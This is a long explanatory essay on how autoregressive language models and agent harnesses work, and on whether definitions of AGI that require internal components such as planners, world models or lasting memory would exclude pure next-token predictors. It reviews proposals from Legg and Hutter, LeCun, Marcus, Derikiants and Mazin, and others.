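# Defining AGI by internal architecture, and whether next-token prediction can produce general intelligence

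## How an autoregressive language model works, and what AGI usually means

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system whose abilities are about as broad as a person's and are at or above human level. Most researchers define it by what a system can do. A minority add conditions on its internal workings, such as requiring a planner, a lasting memory or a world model (an internal representation of how a situation works that the system can use to predict what would happen next). These conditions matter because of large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. At the core of each of these products is a neural network that repeatedly estimates which piece of text comes next. Critics doubt that such a machine could be generally intelligent however well it performs, while others would judge it by performance alone. Assessing these views requires some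 knowledge of what the network computes and what engineers have built around it.

### Predicting the next token

Language models work on tokens, units of text that are usually a word or part of one. Liu (2026), in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, gives the example of "un", "believ" and "able". Engineers fix the vocabulary, the list of possible tokens, before training starts, most often with byte-pair encoding. This procedure finds the two neighbouring symbols that occur together most often in a body of text, merges them into one new symbol, and repeats. Baptista, Stuart and Tran (2026), in *Large Language Models*, apply it to the string "abcababc". The most common pair, "ab", becomes "d", which leaves "dcddc". Then "dc" becomes "e", which leaves "ede". The string has shrunk from eight symbols to three, while the vocabulary has grown from three entries to five. Real vocabularies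 are far larger. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of openly documented models from Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, lists 250,624 tokens for the biggest model.

Given the tokens so far, a language model outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary. That is next-token prediction. It also fixes the probability of any whole text, through an identity from elementary probability theory, the chain rule:

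p(x₁, …, xₙ) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × … × p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

The vertical bar means "given". If a model assigns "the" a probability of 0.10 as the first token, "cat" 0.05 after "the", and "sleeps" 0.20 after "the cat", then the probability of the three-token text "the cat sleeps" is 0.10 × 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.001. A model is autoregressive if it generates a sequence one element at a time, with each element conditioned on those before it.

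The chain rule holds for any probability distribution over texts, so any such distribution can be written as a product of next-token probabilities. Cao and Vempala (2025) make this point in *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction*, but add that the equivalence ignores how much computation each step takes and can fail when a model's computation is limited. Some arguments against language models start from this limitation.

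Pretraining is the stage in which the network learns its probabilities, from a very large collection of text. For each position in a training text, the software takes the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next, and computes the negative of its logarithm. The average over all positions is the loss:

loss = −(1/n) × [log p(x₁) + log p(x₂ | x₁) + … + log p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)]

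For "the cat sleeps" the three terms, in natural logarithms, are 2.30, 3.00 and 1.61, and the loss is 2.30. If training raises the probability of "cat" after "the" from 0.05 to 0.10, the loss falls to 2.07. Confident mistakes raise the loss a lot. If the model gave the true token a probability of 0.0001, for example, that token's term would be 9.21. The training program calculates how a small change in each of the network's parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) would affect the loss, shifts all of them slightly in the direction that lowers it, and repeats this over trillions of tokens.

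Baptista and colleagues show that minimising this loss amounts to minimising the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's distribution over texts and that of the data. This divergence is a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. If the network is flexible enough, the loss is lowest when the model outputs the true conditional probabilities. Pretraining therefore rewards only matching the statistics of text. Whether a network has to acquire anything worth calling understanding to match them well is a separate question.

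The network that computes the probabilities is nearly always a transformer. It turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers (6,144 of them in the largest K2-Horizon model), and passes the vectors through a stack of layers, 61 in that model. In each layer, an operation called attention compares a token's vector with those of earlier tokens, converts the comparisons into weights that add up to one, and uses them to mix information from those tokens into the vector. A small neural network then transforms each vector separately. A mask blocks later tokens, so information flows only from left to right. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into one score per vocabulary entry, and the scores into probabilities. Every token passes through the same number of layers, regardless of how difficult the question is.

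"Autoregressive" and "transformer" mean different things. Baptista and colleagues also describe state-space models, which replace attention but still predict the next token. They describe diffusion language models too, which refine a whole block of text at once, so they are not autoregressive in the usual sense.

To generate text, the software feeds in a prompt, picks one token according to the model's probabilities, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer sequence. It repeats this until the model outputs a special end marker or fills its context window, the maximum number of tokens it can take in. Ordinary generation never changes a token after it is added. The software can pick tokens in several ways. Greedy decoding always takes the most likely token, but this may not produce the most likely text, because a less likely token can lead to a much more likely continuation. Sampling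 draws a token at random in proportion to the probabilities, after a setting called temperature has sharpened or flattened them. For example, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 changes probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02.

### What engineers add to the predictor

A newly pretrained model continues text, which is different from answering a question or completing a task. Companies close most of that gap with post-training, a second round of training. Many of them disclose little about their methods, so open projects give the clearest view. The K2-Horizon team pretrained its largest model on 15.1 trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics and scientific literature, much of it synthetic. The team then trained the model with the same next-token objective on about 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully chosen material, and extended its context window to 512,000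 tokens during this stage.

The objective changed only after that. The team used reinforcement learning to make five specialised versions of the model, including separate versions for search, tool use and scientific reasoning. Each version acted in an environment such as a search engine or a simulated user, a verifier scored the outcome, and training made successful behaviour more likely. The team then merged the five into one model and finished with supervised fine-tuning, which is training on demonstrations of good behaviour. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) lists similar methods for a much smaller open model pretrained on 7.1 trillion tokens, so the approach is not unique to one laboratory.

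Reinforcement learning has a different target from pretraining. In the version that relies on human ratings, known as reinforcement learning from human feedback, the training program maximises

average reward − β × (divergence from the earlier model)

where the reward is a score for a whole response and the number β controls how far the model may drift from where it started. As Baptista and colleagues point out, the model has to generate responses of its own during this stage, whereas pretraining only needs text that already exists. The probabilities change their meaning too. After pretraining they estimate what would come next in the training data; after reinforcement learning they also reflect what earned a high score. Generation still proceeds one token at a time, which is one reason why people disagree about which systems count as "pure" next-token predictors.

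Because a model's output becomes part of its input, it can also write intermediate steps and then use them, which is called chain of thought. A model multiplying 17 by 24 may output "17 × 20 = 340" and "17 × 4 = 68" before "408", and by then both partial results are in its context. Users first got models to write these steps by adding an instruction like "Explain your answer" to the prompt. Later, developers trained models to produce them. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) credits OpenAI's o1, from December 2024, with showing that longer, trained reasoning traces could improve performance in mathematics and coding.

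A language model can give the right answer and still get the steps wrong. Baptista and colleagues gave the 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen-2.5 a puzzle about a man who drives from New York to Philadelphia between nine and noon on Monday and returns by the same route at the same hours on Tuesday. They asked whether there must be some place where he is at the same time on both days, and the model correctly answered yes. When they prompted it for a step-by-step explanation, it produced a long argument that put him in the same position at noon on both days, although he ends the two trips in different cities. The model has less than a hundredth of the parameters of the largest K2-Horizon model, so the case is a poor guide to what current systems can do, but it shows why a correct answer alone may not reveal how a system reached it.

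The software around a model is usually called a harness, and Liu gives the common formula that an agent is a model plus a harness. Without a harness, a model can only output tokens, and it carries nothing over from one run to the next except its parameters. If the model outputs a request in an agreed format, say for a literature search, the harness runs the search, appends the result to the context, and lets the model continue. To provide memory, the harness saves notes to text files or a database and later puts the relevant ones back into the context. According to *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026), a harness also selects what the model receives, handles failures, and determines when to stop. The term's meaning is not yet settled, and *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) presents its own account as a synthesis of current practice rather than a closed definition.

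The division between a model's reasoning and the work of its harness is not always clear in practice. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) assigns all reasoning to the model, and execution, memory and communication to the harness. But in Rethlas, one of the mathematical agents that Liu describes, one agent drafts a proof and another checks it without seeing how the first arrived at it, repeating until the checker finds no errors or gaps. On one problem in algebra, GPT-5.5 inside Rethlas produced a correct proof in 44 minutes, while GPT-5.5 Pro "alone" produced a wrong one. These are selected results from someone who works on such systems. Also, "alone" meant the company's own web interface at its strongest setting, and Liu counts that kind of chat interface as a harness, so the comparison was between two harnesses.

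### Breadth and level

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) traces the term AGI to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud. He described systems that rival or surpass the human brain "in complexity and speed" and that are usable in essentially any operation that would otherwise need human intelligence. Shane Legg independently coined the term again in 2001. Later definitions mostly keep Gubrud's test of usefulness and drop his comparison to the brain.

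Definitions of AGI usually have two dimensions: how many kinds of task a system can handle, and how well it handles them. A chess engine plays chess very well but can do almost nothing else. One of the definitions sampled in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) separates the two explicitly, as the distribution of tasks an agent can solve and the difficulty it can reach on average. People disagree about where to set the bar. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) sets it at the cognitive abilities that well-educated individuals commonly have, and leaves out physical skills. In a framework written at Google DeepMind, Burnell and colleagues propose comparing systems with a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. They deliberately consider what a system accomplishes, not how it does so.

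Capability definitions can contain words that sound like machine parts. Burnell and colleagues list memory and planning, but as abilities. They define memory as storing and retrieving information over time, and they would test the whole system with its built-in tools, so a folder of notes kept by the harness could help a system pass. They concede the awkward result that the intelligence attributed to a model then depends on its harness, rather as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator. Someone who requires memory to be an internal component might refuse to count the folder. *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* (2025) describes the debate as a conflict between performance-centred and process-centred visions, and argues against defining intelligence by performance.

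### Three claims about inner structure

Someone who holds that general intelligence needs a certain internal structure may mean any of three things.

The constitutive claim is that having the structure is part of what general intelligence is. On this view, a system that matched people at every task but had no world model would still not be generally intelligent. Test scores can't refute this claim because it is about what "general intelligence" should mean, and the arguments for and against it are mostly philosophical.

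The practical-necessity claim is an engineering prediction that no buildable system will reach general ability without the structure. Kriuk (2026) makes such a claim in *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence*, an independently published monograph. Kriuk accepts that larger models cover more tasks, but argues that scale alone will not produce AGI because a system must also be able to change its own structure to suit the problem. A transformer does remain a transformer, as Kriuk says, even when a decision tree would suit the problem better, but it does not follow that the transformer will fail at the problem. A single generally able system with a fixed structure would refute the claim.

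The evidential claim is that good performance is weak evidence of general intelligence unless the structure is present. For example, psychologists use false-belief tests to find out whether a child can keep track of what another person wrongly believes. A language model that passes one may have learned the pattern of such tests from its training data, so passing is weak evidence of that ability unless something inside the model represents the other person's belief. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives some reason for caution, since it reports that models that behave in human-like ways often fail after small changes to the task. New and varied tests can reduce this concern, and so can directly studying what the network represents.

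A person can hold one of these claims without holding the others. An engineer can define AGI purely by ability and still bet that language models will never get there without a planner. That engineer accepts practical necessity but rejects the constitutive claim. A philosopher can grant that a next-token predictor might one day outperform every human expert, yet deny that it would be intelligent. Someone with no view about architecture may still want to examine how a system works inside, because any set of tests covers only a small part of what a general intelligence would have to do.

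## Definitions of AGI that require particular internal components

The best-known definitions of AGI ignore what is inside the system. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter published the most mathematical of them in 2007, in *Universal Intelligence*. They wrote that intelligence "measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and turned the sentence into a formula:

intelligence of π = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

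The sum runs over every environment μ that a computer program could generate. V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent π can expect to collect in μ, scaled to at most 1. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that generates the environment, and simpler environments count for more. An environment whose shortest program is ten bits longer than another's gets 1/1,024 of the weight. Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because no algorithm can find K for every environment. The formula is still an example of a pure capability definition, because the agent appears in it only as a rule that turns past observations and rewards into the next action. A brain, a language model and a giant lookup table that followed the same rule would get the same score.

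*Levels of AGI* (2023), by Meredith Ringel Morris, Legg and colleagues at Google DeepMind, explicitly focuses on capabilities rather than processes, so a system can count as AGI without thinking the way people do. It grades systems by breadth and performance, from "Emerging", roughly the level of an unskilled person, to "Superhuman", better than everyone. OpenAI's charter also focuses on capabilities, defining AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. A purely autoregressive language model could meet any of these definitions if it performed well enough.

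Pei Wang, a computer scientist at Temple University, divides definitions of AI into five kinds in *On Defining Artificial Intelligence* (2019). A machine can resemble the human mind in its structure (its parts correspond to those of a brain), its behaviour (it acts like a person, as in the Turing test), its capability (it solves the problems that people solve), its functions (it perceives, reasons, learns and plans) or its principle (it follows the same general rule of rationality). Wang favours principle, and defines intelligence as adapting to an environment while working with insufficient knowledge and resources. *Artificial General Intelligence*, his online introduction to the field, describes a 2006 workshop whose roughly 40 participants agreed on studying intelligence as a whole but had no consensus on what AGI was or how to achieve it.

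Wang's distinction between structure and function is useful for reading these definitions. A requirement that AGI have a planner could be structural, meaning that the system needs a separate part that plans, or functional, meaning only that the system must be able to plan. A single neural network could meet the functional requirement without meeting the structural one. Several of the definitions below are unclear about which kind of requirement they impose.

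### Parts modelled on the human mind

People are the only uncontroversial example of general intelligence, so many researchers start from a theory of how the human mind works and try to build its main parts. This research strategy need not involve any claim about what AGI is. In The Conversation's *Cross-pollination among neuroscience, psychology and AI research yields a foundational understanding*, three researchers in AI and cognitive science describe it as their own approach, but allow that someone might build an AGI in a fundamentally different way.

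Derikiants and Mazin go much further. In 2026 they proposed to define AGI by what it is instead of by what it can do. They require four things:

- a reasoning engine that combines logic, intuition and simulation
- a memory that preserves knowledge over the long term and still adapts
- agency, meaning that the system sets its own goals and pursues them
- metacognition, the ability to examine and improve its own thinking

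They call these properties non-negotiable because, they argue, intelligence emerges from the way the properties work together. This is one of the plainest statements of the constitutive claim. They defend it largely on practical grounds, saying that a structural definition would give engineers a blueprint and let the field measure progress by architectural milestones instead of test scores. That may be true, but a blueprint for building something is different from a definition of it. Plans for a piston engine don't define "engine", for example, because a turbine is also an engine.

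Three of the four requirements could also be read as abilities. An examiner could check from a system's behavior whether it sets goals, remembers what it learned last month, or catches its own mistakes. If a language model did all three, it is unclear whether it would have the required components or only behave as if it did.

*From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* removes this ambiguity. It lists five measurable components and defines a system's AGI level as the number of them it has. For each component, the paper gives an example of what goes wrong when it is missing.

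- *Embodied sensory fusion* combines sight, sound and touch while the system acts in the real world or a good simulation. A system without a body might describe "heavy" perfectly and still not grasp why a large hollow object is easier to lift than a small dense one.
- *Core directives* are built-in drives, such as securing a supply of energy. A system without them stops exploring when its external rewards run out.
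- A *dynamic schemata module* organises knowledge into frameworks that the system keeps revising. A machine that has only learned to saw wood may not realise that it shouldn't saw fabric.
- A *multi-expert architecture* links specialised parts, for instance for vision and language, so that information flows between them in all directions. A less connected system might recognise a bouncing ball and the sound of a drum without understanding that the ball is hitting the drum.
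- An *orchestration layer*, comparable to the brain's prefrontal cortex, coordinates the rest and monitors it for errors. Without one, a system may invent a medical diagnosis and give no warning that the evidence is missing.

The paper also describes a sixth element, interconnectedness, which it predicts will produce consciousness. The levels don't depend on this element because nobody can measure it.

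A system gets credit for a component only if its behaviour shows that it performs the component's function and a dedicated, identifiable module is responsible. A single transformer that learned to coordinate and check its own reasoning would fail the second requirement, however well it did so, because the ability would be a by-product of a monolithic architecture.

Defining AGI by its components can classify systems strangely. A robot vacuum cleaner that returns to its dock when its battery runs low has a dedicated mechanism for securing energy, which is one of the paper's own examples of a core directive. Read literally, the definition might make the vacuum a Level 1 AGI, while a monolithic language model that outperformed every human expert might not reach any level. A deeper problem is that the paper justifies each component by describing a mistake that a machine without it would make.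 If a machine without these components reliably avoided mistakes such as sawing fabric and inventing diagnoses, those reasons would give no grounds for refusing to call it intelligent. They support the practical-necessity claim (a machine without these components will fail) much better than the constitutive claim that the paper needs (having these components is part of what makes a machine an AGI).

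It can also be hard to specify what to look for inside the machine. The paper sketches how the schemata module might handle a new observation. The system estimates the probability that each schema applies. If one probability is above an upper threshold, the system slightly adjusts that schema, and if all are below a lower threshold, it creates a new one. But if there are three schemas, the lower threshold is 0.2, and the probabilities add up to 1, at least one probability must be a third or more. The system can then never create a fourth schema, however novel the observation. Adding a "none of these" option would fix this, and the paper offers the sketch only as a clarification, not as an algorithm. However, the sketch still doesn't give an inspector a clear specification of the component.

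Jeff Hawkins, a neuroscientist and computer designer, based a different list on the neocortex, the outer layer of the brain, in *A Thousand Brains* (2021). In his theory, the neocortex consists of many thousands of similar columns, each of which learns its own models of objects. When a fingertip moves over a coffee cup, a column tracks the finger's position relative to the cup and predicts what it will feel next. Other columns do the same for other fingers or for the eyes, and together they identify the object. Hawkins therefore requires an intelligent machine to learn continuously, learn by moving, have many models instead of one, and store knowledge in reference frames, which are something like map coordinates. He cares more about how a machine learns and stores knowledge than about how well it performs particular tasks, so he comes close to the constitutive claim. A language model whose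 parameters stay fixed after training on text fails at least two of his requirements. But he doesn't object to prediction itself, since the columns in his theory constantly predict their next input.

### From unlimited tasks to values and a world model

Ma, Zhang and Zhu (2023), in *Brain in a Vat*, begin with behaviour and then move to internal mechanisms. They describe four traits of generally intelligent agents, which they say are a description and not a rule-based definition.

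They argue that any threshold for the number of tasks would be arbitrary, because if an agent isn't generally intelligent when it can do N tasks, one more task won't change that. A general agent must therefore be able to do unlimited tasks, and since nobody can list these in advance, it must be able to come up with new ones itself. To do that it needs a value system, which determines what is worth doing, and a world model, which represents what is possible. In their LEGO analogy, the world model contains the bricks and the ways they connect, the value system picks a castle out of everything one could build, and the agent then keeps setting itself small tasks, such as finding the next brick.

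The first step has the same form as the paradox of the heap, in which adding one grain of sand never turns a non-heap into a heap. The paradox shows that "heap" has no sharp boundary, and few people conclude from it that a heap needs infinitely many grains. General intelligence could likewise be a matter of degree. The last step is stronger, since an agent that invents sensible tasks must somehow be sensitive to what is worthwhile and possible. But this is a functional requirement in Wang's sense, so it leaves open whether values and a world model must be separate parts or could be spread through one network.

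Ma and colleagues criticise language models for generating responses from previous tokens on the basis of patterns in text. Their paper's title refers to a thought experiment by the philosopher Hilary Putnam, in which a brain in a vat is connected to a computer that simulates its whole environment. The brain could talk fluently about vats, but its word "vat" would not refer to real vats, because it has never had any contact with one. Ma and colleagues think language models are in the same position. If so, the problem is the lack of contact with things rather than generating one token at a time, since a model that was trained on the same text but refined whole paragraphs at once would lack that contact too.

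They also make the evidential claim, because training data collected from the internet may include the tests that researchers later use. This is a serious worry about any test that has been online for a while. Another piece of their evidence is weaker. They connected two GPT-4 sessions, opened with "It is hot today", and found that the two were soon thanking each other repeatedly, which they take as a sign that the models were cycling through ungrounded symbols. But this is one conversation, and OpenAI had trained GPT-4 to be a polite assistant, so the loop might be better evidence about post-training than about meaning.

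### Whose goals?

The structural definitions contradict each other most clearly about goals. Derikiants and Mazin require a system to set its own goals. Macrine (2026) similarly says in *Beyond the Engine* that the defining challenge of AGI research is to build systems with real autonomous agency, not just sophisticated outputs, and objects that language models have no stake in their own survival. Kyambadde, in a doctoral thesis, treats intentional agency as definitive of what he calls cognitive general intelligence. On his account, an agent's computations must get their meaning directly from the world, not from a designer, and the agent must control its actions in a way that lets them be credited to it. One of the two design principles he derives from this is that the agent needs an internal model.

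Rieckmann also defines AGI by its structure, but with the opposite requirement. He says an AGI preserves what it has learned and applies it across domains "while depending entirely on external agents for goals, constraints, updates, and retraining". A system that chose its own goals would therefore fail his definition, even though it would satisfy Derikiants and Mazin on this point. Today's language models look much closer to meeting Rieckmann's condition, because users give them instructions and developers update them. Whether they qualify would then depend on how well their learning carries over from one domain to another.

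Rieckmann wants to remove comparisons with people because he thinks they get in the way of measuring and governing AI, whereas Derikiants and Mazin want a plan for building an integrated mind. These different purposes lead to different lists, and neither side has made a factual mistake that the other could point out. This makes it difficult to treat any one list as a discovery about what general intelligence is.

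### Components as a way of getting there

Yann LeCun's *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022) contains probably the most influential list of parts. LeCun, who was then chief AI scientist at Meta, presented it as a design for machines that learn, reason and plan. It has six modules. Suppose that a robot has to carry a full cup across a kitchen:

1. The configurator prepares the other modules for this particular task.
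2. The perception module estimates the current state of the kitchen, including where the cup and the obstacles are.
3. The actor proposes a sequence of movements.
4. The world model predicts the states that these movements would lead to.
5. The cost module scores the predicted states, with a high cost for a spill. One part of this module is fixed, and another part learns to anticipate future costs.
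6. The short-term memory stores the states and their costs so that the other modules can use them.

The actor then revises its proposal to lower the predicted cost, and the robot moves once the plan is good enough. The planning loop needs every module. Without a world model, for example, the robot could learn that a movement spills coffee only by making that movement. If it had no cost module, it could predict the spill but would have no basis for avoiding it.

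Ordinary autoregressive generation has no separate step for comparing possible futures before choosing a token. LeCun also wants the world model to predict abstract representations instead of tokens or pixels, which is the idea behind his JEPA designs. His design therefore implicitly excludes a purely autoregressive language model. Showing that no other design can do the same job would require a further engineering argument. LeCun could be right that no other design can do it and still fully accept Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence.

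In *The Next Decade in AI* (2020), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus calls for a hybrid architecture that combines machine learning with symbols, along with a large store of knowledge, mechanisms for reasoning over it, and explicit models of the situation at hand. A symbolic system can hold a rule such as "if x is a parent of y, and y is a parent of z, then x is a grandparent of z". The rule works for any x, y and z, including people the system has never encountered, whereas a network that has learned from examples may go wrong on unfamiliar families. An explicit model records the current situation, such as who is in which room at this point in a story, and the system updates it as people move around.

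Marcus's hybrid could include a language model, so he is objecting to a language model on its own. His objection also appears to be about what will work rather than what "AGI" means. He co-wrote *A Definition of AGI* with 32 other people. *A Definition of AGI* tests abilities and does not require symbols. Co-authors may not agree with every line of a paper, but it would be odd for him to sign this one if he thought AGI required symbols by definition.

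The broadest attack comes from Bui (2025), in *Foundations of Artificial Intelligence Frameworks*, who argues that AGI cannot emerge from current neural networks at any scale. This would rule out autoregressive language models, but also diffusion models and LeCun's design, whose modules are neural networks as well. Surprisingly, Bui's formal definition of AGI contains no architectural condition:

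AGI = α₁A₁ + α₂A₂ + … + αₙAₙ, where every α is greater than 0

The A's are qualities that someone regards as intelligent, and each α is the degree to which a system shows that quality. Bui doesn't fix the list of qualities or set a minimum degree, and concedes that "in a sense, we already have AGI". The case against neural networks therefore has to rest on something other than this definition.

Bui points out that the learning algorithm, rather than the model, does the learning. The algorithm adjusts the network during training, and the network usually stays fixed afterward. Bui also addresses the universal approximation theorem, which people sometimes cite as proof that neural networks can do anything. Roughly, for any continuous function on a bounded region and any margin of error, the theorem guarantees that some network comes within that margin, but it doesn't provide a way to find the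 network. Bui compares this to saying that some English sentence perfectly describes quantum gravity, which is probably true but of no use to a physicist.

The comparison is a good one, but it only shows that the theorem can't be used to argue for neural networks. It doesn't show that they will fail. Bui acknowledges that some methods keep updating a network as it operates, so networks are static because of how developers usually deploy them, which developers could change. Bui also alternates between saying that networks won't achieve general intelligence and saying that whatever they achieve won't be genuine understanding. Better performance could count against the first claim but not the second. As an alternative, Bui outlines a richer formal theory of what a neuron can be, but describes it as a prototype that may not work.

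### Does any definition exclude autoregressive models by name?

The proposals differ in how they treat autoregressive models and in what kind of claim they make:

| Proposal | Purely autoregressive language models | Main claim |
|---|---|---|
| Derikiants and Mazin | Excluded by implication, if the components must be separate parts | Constitutive |
| *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* | Excluded from the higher levels by implication, like other monolithic designs | Constitutive |
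| Hawkins | Excluded by implication if they are fixed after training and learn only from text | Close to constitutive |
| Ma and colleagues | Criticised for how they generate text, but excluded for lack of grounding | Constitutive and evidential |
| Rieckmann | Left in | Constitutive |
| LeCun (2022) | Excluded by implication | Practical necessity |
| Marcus | Allowed as one part of a hybrid | Practical necessity |
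| Bui | Excluded along with current neural networks in general | Mainly practical necessity |

None of these lists of requirements explicitly excludes autoregressive systems, and neither do the definitions by Legg and Hutter, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. A definition that rules out language models does so by requiring something its supporters think these models lack, so it rules them out only as long as the supporters are right.

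*Meaning Is All You Need*, a companion paper by Derikiants and Mazin, comes closest to identifying a cause. They blame "the autoregressive nature of modern systems" for three barriers to AGI: irreversible hallucinations, decisions that nobody can inspect, and the inability to keep learning without catastrophic forgetting, in which new training overwrites old knowledge. Only the first has much to do with being autoregressive. A system that can't revise the tokens it has written may well get stuck with a false statement. But all kinds of large neural networks, including those that classify images and generate no sequence, make opaque decisions. Catastrophic forgetting happens when a network stores all its knowledge in shared parameters and then adjusts them, and it affects networks whatever they predict.

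The paper's remedy is Embryo AGI, the authors' own modular system, which keeps its knowledge in an explicit world model, separate from the processing. They claim it is completely free of hallucinations because it checks everything it generates against a graph of known facts. This check can stop the system from contradicting the graph, but it can't catch errors in the graph itself.

### An ability test that penalises workarounds

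*A Definition of AGI* is harder to classify because it uses the language of internal components to describe abilities. It sets out to measure ten "core cognitive components" and reports that current systems have serious deficits in their "cognitive machinery". An examiner might test long-term memory storage, for example, by checking whether a system can recall the gist of a story after a delay, or keep following a user's preferences without a reminder. Each ability is worth 10% of the total, and a system counts as AGI at 100%.

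| Ability (maximum 10% each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
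| Total | 27% | 57% |

Most of the gain came from mathematics, reasoning, and processing images and sound. The score for long-term memory storage stayed at zero. The project's website still listed only these two models in August 2026, so the scores are weak evidence about the systems that companies have released since GPT-5.

The score of zero depends largely on what counts as memory in the test. *A Definition of AGI* aims to measure the underlying ability, so it treats very long context windows and external search tools as what it calls compensatory strategies for poor memory. Burnell and colleagues, by contrast, would allow built-in tools. The memory score in *A Definition of AGI* depends partly on how a system works internally, since two systems could remember the same story equally well and one would lose marks for how it did so.

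This rule is hard to apply consistently. A chain of thought also uses one strength, writing, to compensate for a limitation, the fixed amount of computation per token. Yet the examiners let GPT-5 answer in its "Auto" mode, in which it can reason at length before answering. A person who does long division on paper uses a similar workaround.

The ten abilities come from Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a classification of human abilities based on more than a century of test results. Psychologists built it mainly through factor analysis, a statistical method that finds groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well or badly. This work is good evidence about how abilities vary among people, but it doesn't show that a machine needs the same ten or that each should count for a tenth of the score. The choice of abilities can reverse the verdict on whether a system is AGI. If we put these ten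 into Bui's formula, which requires some amount of every quality, GPT-4 fails on four of them and GPT-5 fails on one, even though Bui thinks that in a sense AGI already exists.

A system with no long-term storage can score at most 90%, and the pass mark is 100%, so it fails however well it does on everything else. For a model whose parameters stay fixed after training and whose external notes don't count as storage, this is almost an architectural exclusion. But the obstacle is the lack of lasting learning, so a model that predicted one token at a time and updated its parameters every night could pass.

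### LeCun's alternative to AGI

*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) proposes dropping the term AGI. LeCun is one of the four authors, so the paper is good evidence of whether he regards a world model as part of the definition of intelligence or as a way to achieve it.

They say that a useful definition must be feasible, consistent and assessable, and that existing definitions fail on at least one count. Legg and Hutter's definition is not feasible, because no system with finite resources could do well in every computable environment. Definitions based on human abilities are inconsistent, because human abilities aren't general. Magnus Carlsen, for instance, is widely regarded as the greatest chess player of all time, but ordinary computers can easily beat him, so he is good at chess only compared with other people.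 OpenAI's definition is not assessable, because it would require testing an ever-growing set of tasks.

Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk have objected that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. In their view, the human brain is general because it could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real people have limited time, memory and attention, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems. That seems right, but most people who call human intelligence "general" mean only that it covers a wide range of the problems people care about, which is a consistent use of the word.

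Goldfeder and colleagues propose replacing AGI with Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (SAI). An SAI system can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and can learn useful tasks beyond human ability. The researchers measure this by how quickly a system acquires new skills, so they don't have to extend the measure every time someone thinks of another task, as they would with a list of competences. But if one system masters chess in an hour and surgery in a year, and another does the reverse, we can't say which adapts faster overall until someone decides how much each task matters. Goldfeder and colleagues deliberately leave open how to define useful tasks, so we can't yet fully assess whether a system meets their own definition.

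Goldfeder and colleagues briefly consider what they call the internalist view, on which a system that passed every test would still only simulate intelligence if it had no subjective experience. They set this view aside because no test could refute it. That objection doesn't directly apply to planners and world models, which researchers can at least look for inside a machine. But their definition of SAI doesn't require those components either, since they write that it "doesn't dictate a specific architecture".

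The paper then recommends world models, which should help a system handle a new task with few or no examples because they allow it to plan. It also recommends self-supervised learning, in which a system learns from the structure of unlabelled data. This doesn't count against language models, since next-token prediction is itself a form of self-supervised learning, and the paper credits it with the rise of the GPT models. The disagreement is over what a system should predict, and the paper suggests that abstract representations will work better than tokens.

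They say in one place that world models "may help", and more confidently in another that progress won't come from a single architecture optimised for next-token prediction. Both are predictions about engineering, and neither implies that such a system couldn't count as intelligent. If a pure next-token predictor learned new skills fast enough, it would satisfy the definition LeCun has signed. He expects it won't, and one of his main reasons is that its errors build up as it generates more tokens.

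## What the phrase "purely autoregressive" excludes

Suppose a committee's definition of AGI says that "a purely autoregressive language model does not qualify." This exclusion is imprecise because people use "purely autoregressive" to describe four different things, even though "autoregressive" itself has a standard mathematical meaning.

- *Training objective*: next-token prediction is the only thing that engineers have trained the model to do.
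- *Output order*: the model writes one token at a time from left to right, and never changes a token afterward.
- *Network design*: the network looks only at earlier tokens, and runs through its layers once for each token it writes.
- *Whole system*: the product consists of a model that writes token by token and the loop that appends each new token, with no tools, stored memory or other parts.

Common objections to language models are about different items on this list. LeCun's worry that errors build up is about output order, while the complaint that a model merely imitates text is about its training objective. The objection that a model can't think longer about a harder question is about network design, and the objection that it forgets everything between conversations is about the whole system. Engineers can fix one of these problems without fixing the others, so a product can be purely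 autoregressive in one sense and not in another.

### Output order alone excludes very little

A program could store three finished sentences and pick one at random: "the cat sleeps" with probability 0.5, "the cat eats" with probability 0.3, and "a dog barks" with probability 0.2. It never predicts a next word, but the chain rule of probability lets us describe its output as if it did. The first word is "the" with probability 0.8, the second is then certain to be "cat", and the third is "sleeps" with probability 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625. Multiplying 0.8 × 1 × 0.625 gives 0.5, the original probability of "the cat sleeps". A next-token predictor with these probabilities would write each sentence as often as the program does, so nobody could tell the two apart from their output.

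The output of any source of text, including a person at a keyboard, can also be expressed as next-token probabilities, so if the committee excluded systems on that basis, it would exclude everything that writes. *Thinking into the Future* (2026) stresses that going left to right is only one way to factorise the probability of a text, and one could just as well start from the last word. The exclusion therefore has to concern how a system produces its text.

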